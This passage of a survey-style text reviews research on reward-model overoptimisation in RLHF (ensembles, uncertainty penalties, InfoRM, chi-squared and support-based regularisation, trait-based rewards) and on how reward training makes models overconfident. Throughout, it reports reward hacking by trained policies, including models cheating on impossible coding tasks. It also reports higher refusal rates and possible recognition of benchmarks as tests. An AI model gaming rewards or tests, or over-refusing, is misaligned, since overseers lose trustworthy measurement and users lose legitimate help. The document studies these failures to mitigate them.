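At small $\beta$, the variance penalty pushes the score below both members' scores. The table's variance is the sum of squared deviations divided by the number of members. Hahami and colleagues divide by one less, which doubles the variance here and lowers the penalised score at $\beta = 1$ from 1.50 to 1.00. They still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because the later terms are even harder to estimate than the variance, which has a typical error of about 71% when estimated from five members.

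If the same $\beta$ is also the KL coefficient, the optimal policy under the pessimistic reward multiplies the answer's reference probability, before rescaling, by the harmonic mean of the factors that each member alone would give. At $\beta = 1$, those factors are 2.7 for the first member and 20.1 for the second, and their harmonic mean is 4.8. Averaging the scores instead gives the geometric mean, 7.4. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic reward, by Bayesian averaging over the uncertainty, which gives the ordinary mean, 11.4. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify pessimism, and the case for it depends on training favouring answers whose scores are mistakenly high.

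The formula also needs all the members' scores to be on a common scale. Comparisons don't fix a zero point, so one member could score every answer 10 points higher than the others do, and its scores would then never be the worst case. Hahami and colleagues give only theoretical results.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had already tested the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, and each ensemble usually had five much smaller proxy models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In one condition they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among annotators.

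With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxy reward models improved the final gold reward over a single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. When the labels were noisy, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the lowest score or penalising variance among the scores did not. Under PPO, these last two methods reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, and its policy ended up considerably worse.

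An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members disagree. If all five members overrate a padded answer by two points, the mean, the worst case and the variance-penalised score are all two points too high. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found several kinds of reward hacking that persisted because every member made some of the same mistakes. Ensembles whose members differed in their pretraining seeds generalised better than those that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both beat single reward models. As part of their evidence of overoptimisation, they showed that some policies raised the score of one reward model without raising the score of another trained on the same data.

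Pretraining the members of an ensemble separately can't fix an error that comes from the comparisons. In the earlier example, some evasive replies won both of their comparisons by luck, and every member would tend to overrate those replies, whatever its seed.

### Penalising unusual answers

Training and running several reward models is also expensive. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, estimate uncertainty with one reward model and a small extra network. They train the extra network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are worse on unusual answers, so best-of-n sampling can choose the answer with the highest value of

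$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $T$ is the vector of features, $P$ is the prediction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested the method on benchmark questions with known answers, using a 3B Llama model and up to 512 answers per question. The extra network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. MATH-500 has harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers a range of other reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy reached at any number of answers per question, then the accuracy at 512.

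| Choose answers by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two unfamiliar sets, the method succeeded mainly by choosing typical answers, and it worked best when it ignored the reward model's score. A version that predicted the features of a random network prevented much less of the decline on GSM8K, so the reward model's features were still useful.

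Choosing a typical answer is likely to work when a question has one right answer that the model often finds. For stories or advice, it could make answers even more alike than reward training already makes them.

### Changing what the reward model learns

Other methods try to keep the reward model from learning shortcuts in the first place. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use an information bottleneck. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each comparison $X$ into a noisy internal summary $S$ and computes the scores from $S$ alone. Training aims to maximise

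$$I(S;Y) - c\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $Y$ is the annotator's choice, $c$ is a weight and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The summary should therefore retain whatever predicts the choice and discard the rest. But the objective still favours keeping a shortcut such as length if longer answers win more often in the data.

Miao and colleagues found that answers GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay far from the fine-tuned model's answers in the space of summaries. Their second remedy therefore subtracts a multiple of that distance from the reward during policy training. The distance accounts for how much ordinary answers vary in each direction, so the penalty is larger for a shift in a direction where they vary little.

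GPT-4 also judged the finished policies against policies trained on an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. Each cell in the table gives wins, then losses, and the rest were ties.

| Policy model | InfoRM, helpfulness prompts | InfoRM, harmlessness prompts | InfoRM with distance penalty, harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4%, 9.9% | 34.9%, 28.4% | 42.8%, 16.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5%, 9.1% | 37.6%, 32.9% | 45.2%, 20.2% |
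| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1%, 14.7% | 29.7%, 37.8% | 33.9%, 27.1% |

InfoRM has a large advantage on helpfulness, but it needed the distance penalty to win consistently on harmlessness. It also beat ensembles, winning 44.0% of comparisons against a worst-case ensemble and losing 17.7% on Llama 2 with helpfulness prompts. Since the same AI model identified the hacked answers and judged the results, tests with human judges would be a valuable check.

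*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward from a small number of factors. The reward is $\theta^\top \Phi$, where $\theta$ lists the strengths of the factors in a given answer and $\Phi$ lists weights shared by all answers. No entry in either list can be negative, and under the prior most are close to zero. The model learns probability distributions for both lists, so it represents noise in people's choices as well as uncertainty about the weights.

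Duan and colleagues report less overoptimisation and better results on unfamiliar data than with strong alternatives. A developer can inspect a score built this way more easily by looking at which factors contributed to it. But no factor can subtract points, so a false claim can lower the score only by reducing a positive factor, such as one for accuracy, and the model has to learn that factor from the comparisons.

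A more direct approach is to train the reward model against the answers that exploit it. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly use it to pick the best of 64 answers. They then adjust it to score those picks lower relative to a reference policy's answers, while still fitting the human comparisons. This should lower the scores of overrated answers that the comparisons don't support, while letting good answers that they do support keep their high scores.

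They trained 1B models to summarise Reddit posts and had an AI judge compare the summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate and divergence with KL penalty | Win rate and divergence without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2%, 9.2 nats | 7.2%, 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | 36.0%, 11.6 nats | 40.8%, 114.0 nats |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a very poor policy, but the pessimistic one produced a good policy. A large divergence is therefore not harmful in itself. The practical gain from pessimism is much smaller, because an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did almost as well.

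### Keeping rewards separate

None of these methods recovers distinctions lost by merging comparisons from different aims or groups. For example, when Siththaranjan and colleagues pooled helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the reward model learned a compromise that nobody had chosen. Training one reward model for each aim or group keeps the scores separate, so a developer can change how to combine them without collecting the comparisons again.

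*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots using comparisons from teachers with different preferences. In one task, one teacher prefers a robot that runs fast and another prefers one that saves energy. LEMUR learns a separate reward model from each teacher's comparisons. It then trains six policies, each on a different weighted sum of the two rewards, and adjusts the weights during training to cover the useful tradeoffs. The policies share their recorded experience, and LEMUR rescores all of it whenever a reward model changes, so no policy learns from outdated rewards.

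LEMUR produces a set of policies rather than one compromise between the teachers, and each person picks the policy that suits them best.

Adikari and colleagues measured success by the simulated teachers' true rewards. LEMUR came closest to policies trained directly on those rewards, while pooling all the comparisons or averaging the learned rewards achieved little. The comparison somewhat favoured LEMUR, because each teacher's result came from the best policy in a method's set, and some rival methods had only one policy. Against a rival that also had six policies, LEMUR covered clearly more of the possible tradeoffs in only one of four environments. In the small tests with people, two of the researchers acted as teachers and answered 200 questions each. LEMUR has not been applied to language models, where each of the separate reward models could have errors that the policy learns to exploit.

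Someone must still choose between the aims. With merged labels, annotators do so without knowing it. With a weighted sum, the developer chooses, and with a set of policies, whoever selects a policy does. Letting each user choose may work well for tone or length, but it is a poor way to decide how much harmful help a public chatbot should give.

### What each penalty rules out

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty gave little benefit beyond that of stopping training early. One reason may be that the penalty stays small even when a rare answer becomes common. If the policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives one time in a million, the KL divergence is only 13.8 nats, but the $\chi^2$ divergence is 999,999.

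A $\chi^2$ penalty therefore makes it extremely costly to rely on very rare answers. If training maximises the average reward minus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier grows in proportion to the score above $\lambda$, not exponentially, and answers that score below $\lambda$ disappear altogether.

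In the example about South Africa's president, a rare reply that names nobody mistakenly gets the highest score. The table shows how the two optimal policies differ on this example when their average scores are equal.

| Average score | Penalty | Zuma | Ramaphosa | Names nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 | KL | 15% | 63% | 22% |
| 1.06 | $\chi^2$ | 0% | 94% | 6% |
| 1.50 | KL | 3% | 44% | 53% |
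| 1.50 | $\chi^2$ | 0% | 50% | 50% |

At the lower average score, the $\chi^2$ penalty gives far more right answers, because it removes the wrong name before it makes the rare empty reply common. Most of this advantage disappears under stronger optimisation, because a penalty can delay the point at which the model exploits an error in the score but doesn't correct the score.

The experimental evidence for $\chi^2$ is less impressive. Xu and colleagues reimplemented χPO, a 2024 variant of DPO based on this divergence. Its summaries beat human ones in 39.2% of comparisons, against 38.8% for ordinary DPO. On a task where the model had to continue film reviews positively and the researchers knew the true reward, χPO scored 92.8 and DPO scored 95.0.

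Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, restrict the policy using the reward model's training data instead of the reference policy. They train the reward model both to score the answers people compared and to predict each next token in them. If the policy uses a token that this data doesn't support at that point in the answer, training assigns the continuation the lowest possible value. In theory, supported tokens keep their usual value, so the policy can move far from the reference model while staying within what the data supports. Because a language model gives every token some probability, applying the rule requires a small probability cutoff.

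Their measurements support the idea behind the rule. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the answers contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones. In training runs with three sizes of proxy, the method produced the highest gold reward and avoided the later fall in gold reward. The KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models mostly did not prevent that fall, although Coste and colleagues had found ensembles more effective. These results rely on an 8B gold model instead of human judgements.

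The rule would stop a policy from earning a high score with gibberish, but not with flattery or padding, which consist of ordinary tokens. As Dai and colleagues acknowledge, it also assumes that the reward model is reliable on familiar answers, and an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answer.

### Rewarding good behaviour directly

A reward can also improve behaviour well beyond the examples used in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by replacing 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with invented conversations about health, law, business and other subjects. Each conversation targeted one of fifteen traits, such as honesty, openness to correction or caution about irreversible harm, and came with criteria for a good response.

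Compared with a model trained with the same amount of computation on the usual data alone, the new model did better on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for multiple testing, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. The benchmarks covered deception, reward hacking, safety and health, and some used criteria written by doctors.

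Training on health conversations alone also improved scores on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, which encourage cheating, the score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, though the model still cheated often.

The most informative control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. It produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, while rewarding beneficial traits improved results on seven of them. The gains therefore came from what the reward measured, not simply from practising on difficult conversations.

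Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The new model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only cases where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It may also have identified some benchmarks as tests. On 16 evaluations based on real user traffic, where this is less likely, it did better on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

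These results fit the prediction that failures lessen when the reward captures more of what people want. They also count against blaming the failures on the use of a single number, since changing what the reward measured was enough to make a large difference. OpenAI's researchers chose the fifteen traits to measure, and they say the choice of values for advanced AI should involve public deliberation and democratic input.

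## How reward training makes models overconfident

A reward can rank every answer correctly and still make a model overconfident. Training concentrates probability on the most likely answer, which is called sharpening, and the probabilities stop matching how often the answers are right. Reward models can also encourage overconfidence by scoring confident wording too highly. A reward that checks only whether the answer is right does nothing to correct the confidence that a model states. Sharpening distorts confidence measured from token probabilities, while the other effects concern stated confidence. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from measuring different kinds of confidence.

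### Sharpening under a correct reward

Suppose a model faces many obscure questions that it can't tell apart, each with two plausible answers. Answer A is right on 60% of them and answer B on 40%. A calibrated reference model gives A with probability 0.6. A verifiable reward pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4. The closed-form optimum for the KL-penalised objective then gives

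$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\; e^{(0.6-0.4)/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are $1.5 \times e^2 = 11.1$, so the policy gives A 92% of the time and B 8%.

| Policy | Probability of A | Answers that are right | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 52% | 0.67 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.65 | 53% | 0.68 |
| Optimum, β = 0.2 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.78 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 58% | 1.05 |
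| Optimum, β = 0.05 | 0.99 | 60% | 1.77 |

The reward is unbiased, and the policy gets more questions right. But it now gives A a probability of 92%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. This overconfidence grows with optimisation even though the reward ranks the answers correctly, which is evidence against the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A defender of the hypothesis could correctly reply that the score left out calibration, but a user who reads a single answer never sees its probability and may not miss calibration.

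The last column of the table shows why pretraining has the opposite effect. Cross-entropy, the loss for next-token prediction, is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%, the share of cases in which A is right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this reasoning to whole answers. If a model is 70% confident on questions that it gets right 60% of the time, slightly lowering the probability of its most probable answers would reduce its loss. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They also conjecture that pretraining makes these adjustments when the model can easily predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will give. Their evidence for this conjecture is partly theoretical and partly experimental.

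Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, that without a term to encourage randomness, any policy that maximises accuracy puts all its probability on one response. This isn't always true, because a policy that spreads its probability over several right responses also earns the full reward. But on questions that the model can't tell apart, A earns more than any mixture of A and B, so the optimal policy without a penalty always gives A.

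### What the early studies measured

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran a quick experiment on a policy trained with RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its token probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature adjustment largely fixed them on several tasks. Adjusting by temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. They used $T = 2.5$ for every task.

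Sharpening explains why this can work. If the reference model is calibrated and gives the more likely of two answers probability $p$, the optimal policy's log-odds for that answer are $\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{\beta}$. These log-odds increase with $p$, so ranking questions by confidence gives the same order as before. At $\beta = 0.1$, a temperature of 5 comes close to restoring the original probabilities.

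| Reference model (calibrated) | After reward training, β = 0.1 | Then with temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.917 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.998 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.99996 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | above 0.999999 | 0.95 |

The temperature adjustment works only while those tiny differences near 1 remain. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

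OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training, which is everything done to a model after pretraining. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the post-trained model was less well calibrated. Since post-training has several stages, the plots can't show how much of the decline in calibration came from the reward.

Later that year, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). They asked five RLHF models factual questions and measured their confidence in two ways. The first was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common answer, which estimates the probability the model gives it. The second was the probability the model stated when asked. On a set of trivia questions, stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE)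 for all five models. Results on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, were more mixed.

| Model | Sampled probability | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

For both Claude models, stated confidence was worse when the model gave only one guess. Asking for four guesses, with a probability for each, helped every model, perhaps because it made the model account for possible errors.

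These findings are compatible because sharpening changes how often the policy answers A, but need not change the probability it writes when asked how likely A is to be right. Suppose A is right about 60% of the time. A model could answer A 92% of the time and still write "about 60%" when asked. Its token probabilities would then be badly calibrated even though its stated confidence was well calibrated. A suitable temperature would correct much of the error in the token probabilities.

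The advantage of stated confidence depends on the model and the prompt. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage, whether or not their answers are right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but that it lies almost at right angles to the signal for stated confidence. A model may therefore contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

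### How much of the damage comes from the reward

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so it should do little harm to calibration if sharpening is the main cause. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three versions of Mistral-7B. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. The base and supervised versions were both better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

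Across more than 650 evaluations of models with up to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many of the instruction-tuned ones were overconfident. Rewards can't explain every failure, since base models became underconfident on maths when they reasoned step by step. This happened because their most common answer was almost always right, even when it made up only a modest share of the samples.

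*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning, meaning supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers, significantly harmed calibration in its experiments, and that RLHF afterwards had little further effect. The harm grew with longer fine-tuning and with synthetic data that matched natural text poorly. These results can be partly reconciled with the view that reward training causes overconfidence. Cross-entropy training encourages calibration only on the text that the model trains on, so a narrow set of confident, machine-written answers can teach probabilities that are wrong elsewhere. A light round of RLHF might then sharpen those probabilities very little.

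*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, the tuned versions had 3.7 points higher accuracy but 13.1 points higher expected calibration error (ECE). Adding the chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is in a conversation, raised ECE by another 2.7 points. Adding a template involves no reward training, so at least that part of the overconfidence needs another explanation.

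### Raters and reward models that dislike hedging

Models may learn overconfident wording from the people who compare their answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", and of uncertainty, such as "maybe". Uncertain wording appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters therefore slightly preferred plain statements to both hedges and emphatic certainty.

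Plain statements still convey confidence. In a study with 25 participants, Zhou and colleagues showed people the opening of an AI system's reply to a hard question about a capital city and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

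Raters in the preference data reject hedged answers only slightly more often than plain ones, and they may do so for reasons other than a dislike of hedging. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine language models to express their confidence, answers with uncertain wording were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers with confident wording. If the preference datasets follow a similar pattern, raters could be rejecting hedged answers more often because more of them are wrong.

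A reward model trained on these datasets penalised hedging far more heavily. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed uncertainty −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and uncertain openings means the plain one wins 99.7% of comparisons. The test used only fragments such as "I think it's", with no answer attached, so the scores may not carry over to full replies.

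*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whole answers. A reward model that can judge a task should score any right answer above a wrong one. It should score a direct right answer at least as high as a hedged one, and a hedged wrong answer higher than a direct one. Every reward model tested scored direct wrong answers significantly higher than hedged ones. A method for removing this bias reduced it in every model.

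Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence by holding the answer fixed. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, in which one answer is known to be better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each, with a prompt explaining the scale. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. When the two answers were identical apart from this line, reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the higher number, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had the low number and the worse answer had the high one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the confidence lines.

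Leng and colleagues then compared models before and after reward training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, supervised models gave a range of confidence scores, while the versions trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones. This fits the bias in the reward models, though the comparison can't separate the effect of that bias from other effects of the same training.

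They proposed two remedies. PPO-M changes the reward model by further training on copies of the comparison data with random confidence scores attached. If $h$ and $l$ stand for a high and a low score, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,h)-r(y_w,l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(r(y_l,l)-r(y_l,h)\big).$$

The reward model learns to favour high confidence on answers that people chose and low confidence on answers that they rejected. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and corrects its output during policy training. It removes the confidence line, scores the bare answer to get $\hat r$, and compares that score with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores:

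$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 2, an answer that scores 3 earns 3.8 when the model states 90% confidence and 2.4 when it states 20%. An answer that scores 1 earns 0.2 at 90% and 1.6 at 20%.

The table gives the ECE of stated confidence for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first.

| Questions | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
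|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but it lowered Llama's ECE on four of the six sets. It raised Mistral-7B's ECE on five, mostly by very small amounts. Changes in accuracy explain much of this. When a model is overconfident in every confidence bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%, so its average confidence would have risen from 92.6% to 93.7% even as its ECE fell. The same calculation gives a rise in confidence of at most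 two percentage points for both models on all six sets. The supervised models were already extremely confident, so PPO had little room to increase their confidence.

Both remedies lowered ECE on every set in the table and kept the models' scores on general chat benchmarks close to those of ordinary PPO. They were less successful at teaching the model which of its answers were wrong. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In these tests, PPO-C's AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.59, about the same as before training. ECE fell largely because confidence dropped on right and wrong answers alike.

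The design of PPO-C may be partly responsible. Its bonus is linear in $s$, so stating a confidence of 0 or 10 out of 10 always maximizes the expected bonus. Proper scoring rules avoid this fault. PPO-C also compares scores from different prompts, although the comparisons used to train a reward model determine only the score differences between answers to the same prompt. A version of PPO-M for DPO did better at separating right answers from wrong ones, raising a Mistral model's AUROC on SciQ from 0.58 to 0.72.

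### Rewards that ignore stated confidence

Replacing the reward model with an answer checker removes the bias towards confident wording, but it doesn't encourage honesty about confidence either. If a model writes an answer $y$ and then a confidence statement $s$, and the reward $r(y)$ depends only on the answer, the KL-penalised optimum is

$$\pi^*(y,s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid y).$$

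The reward changes how often each answer appears, but not the distribution of confidence statements that follow a given answer. If the reference model outputs "90% sure" after answers that are right 60% of the time, the trained policy will too. Average stated confidence can still rise, because training makes right answers more frequent and the reference model may already state more confidence after them. In real training, the same weights produce the answer and the confidence statement, so changing one can also change the other.

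Ma and colleagues measured the effect of a correctness reward on both kinds of confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on maths problems with GRPO, which rewards each answer relative to others in its group. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, average token-probability confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table gives averages over five sets of maths problems. The last two methods listed reward calibration as well as correctness.

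| Training | Confidence measured | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | Token probability | 49.0% | 0.311 |
| GRPO | Token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Before GRPO | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO with a calibration term in the same reward (RLCR) | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards for answer and confidence (DCPO) | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

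GRPO lowered ECE for both measures of confidence because accuracy rose by about 11 points. Ma and colleagues still describe calibration as degenerating, citing a second metric that counts only bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. For token probabilities, this metric rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their definition it can never exceed ECE, but the reported values do, so the two must have been computed with different bins or weights. The fall in the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.61 to 0.53 is better evidence of harm, because it left the model's stated confidence almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

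They argue that one reward can't easily improve both accuracy and calibration. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, an update that makes right answers more common also raises average confidence, which is the wrong direction for an overconfident model. Their proof assumes that the accuracy confidence should match stays fixed. In practice accuracy also rises and can close the gap between the two, as it did here, so the conflict is less severe than the theorem suggests.

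DCPO, a proposed remedy, has the model write its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reasoning and answer earn a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The confidence earns more reward the closer it is to a target, which blends whether this answer was right with the share of right answers among the eight the model sampled for the same problem. Each reward updates only the tokens in its own part, so the model can't increase its confidence reward by choosing easier reasoning or worse answers.

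Without separate updates, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. Removing the part of the target that depends on the individual answer raised ECE to 0.209. Removing the group's share of right answers raised it only to 0.138. That change should have done more harm, because the penalty is the absolute distance from the target. When the target is always 1 or 0, a model that is right 60% of the time is penalized 0.40 on average for stating 100% confidence and 0.48 for stating 60%. The harm may have been small because a model that has finished its reasoning can often tell whether it succeeded. All these results come from one 8B model, although DCPO also lowered ECE on programming tasks.

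### Confidence in recent frontier models

Developers rarely release the base versions of their strongest models, so outsiders can measure these models' confidence but not how much reward training changed it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave that its answer was right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The paper used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random while stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875.

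| Answerer | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | not given here | 0.367 |

Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 0.103, and it was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so modern training does not inevitably make models overconfident. Overconfidence remains common, however, and five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser.

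The Brier score also rewards accuracy, which hides a difference between the volunteer and the best models. Someone who stated 70.5% confidence on every question and was right 70.5% of the time would score 0.208, and the volunteer's score was half that. The equivalent figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.143, so its confidence statements improved its score by only 28%. The volunteer was better at telling which answers were right, although one person with a minute per question and internet access is a limited baseline.

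Models may judge finished answers better than their chances on hard work they haven't started. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved math problems from geometric analysis, choosing only those it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave a probability for each and then tried them all. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled nine of the 87, or 10.3%. Its expected calibration error was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 that results from forecasting 50% every time.

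A calibrated forecaster's 60% forecasts should come true 60% of the time however it picks its problems, so the model's overconfidence isn't explained by its having chosen its own. The forecasts were still informative. Their AUROC was 0.71, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use the forecasts to decide which problem to try first, but not to judge whether an attempt is likely to succeed.

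## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

Language models often invent an answer when they could say they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe how they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January). His birthday is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues explain separately where such invented answers come from and why later training hasn't removed them. The first explanation involves only next-token prediction, so it would hold even if nobody had ever trained a model on a reward.

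### Errors that begin in pretraining

Their main result is that producing only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid text. Take a finite set of plausible texts, of which some are valid ($V$) and the rest are errors ($E$), and suppose the training text contains no errors. Now build a classification test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier: label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Then

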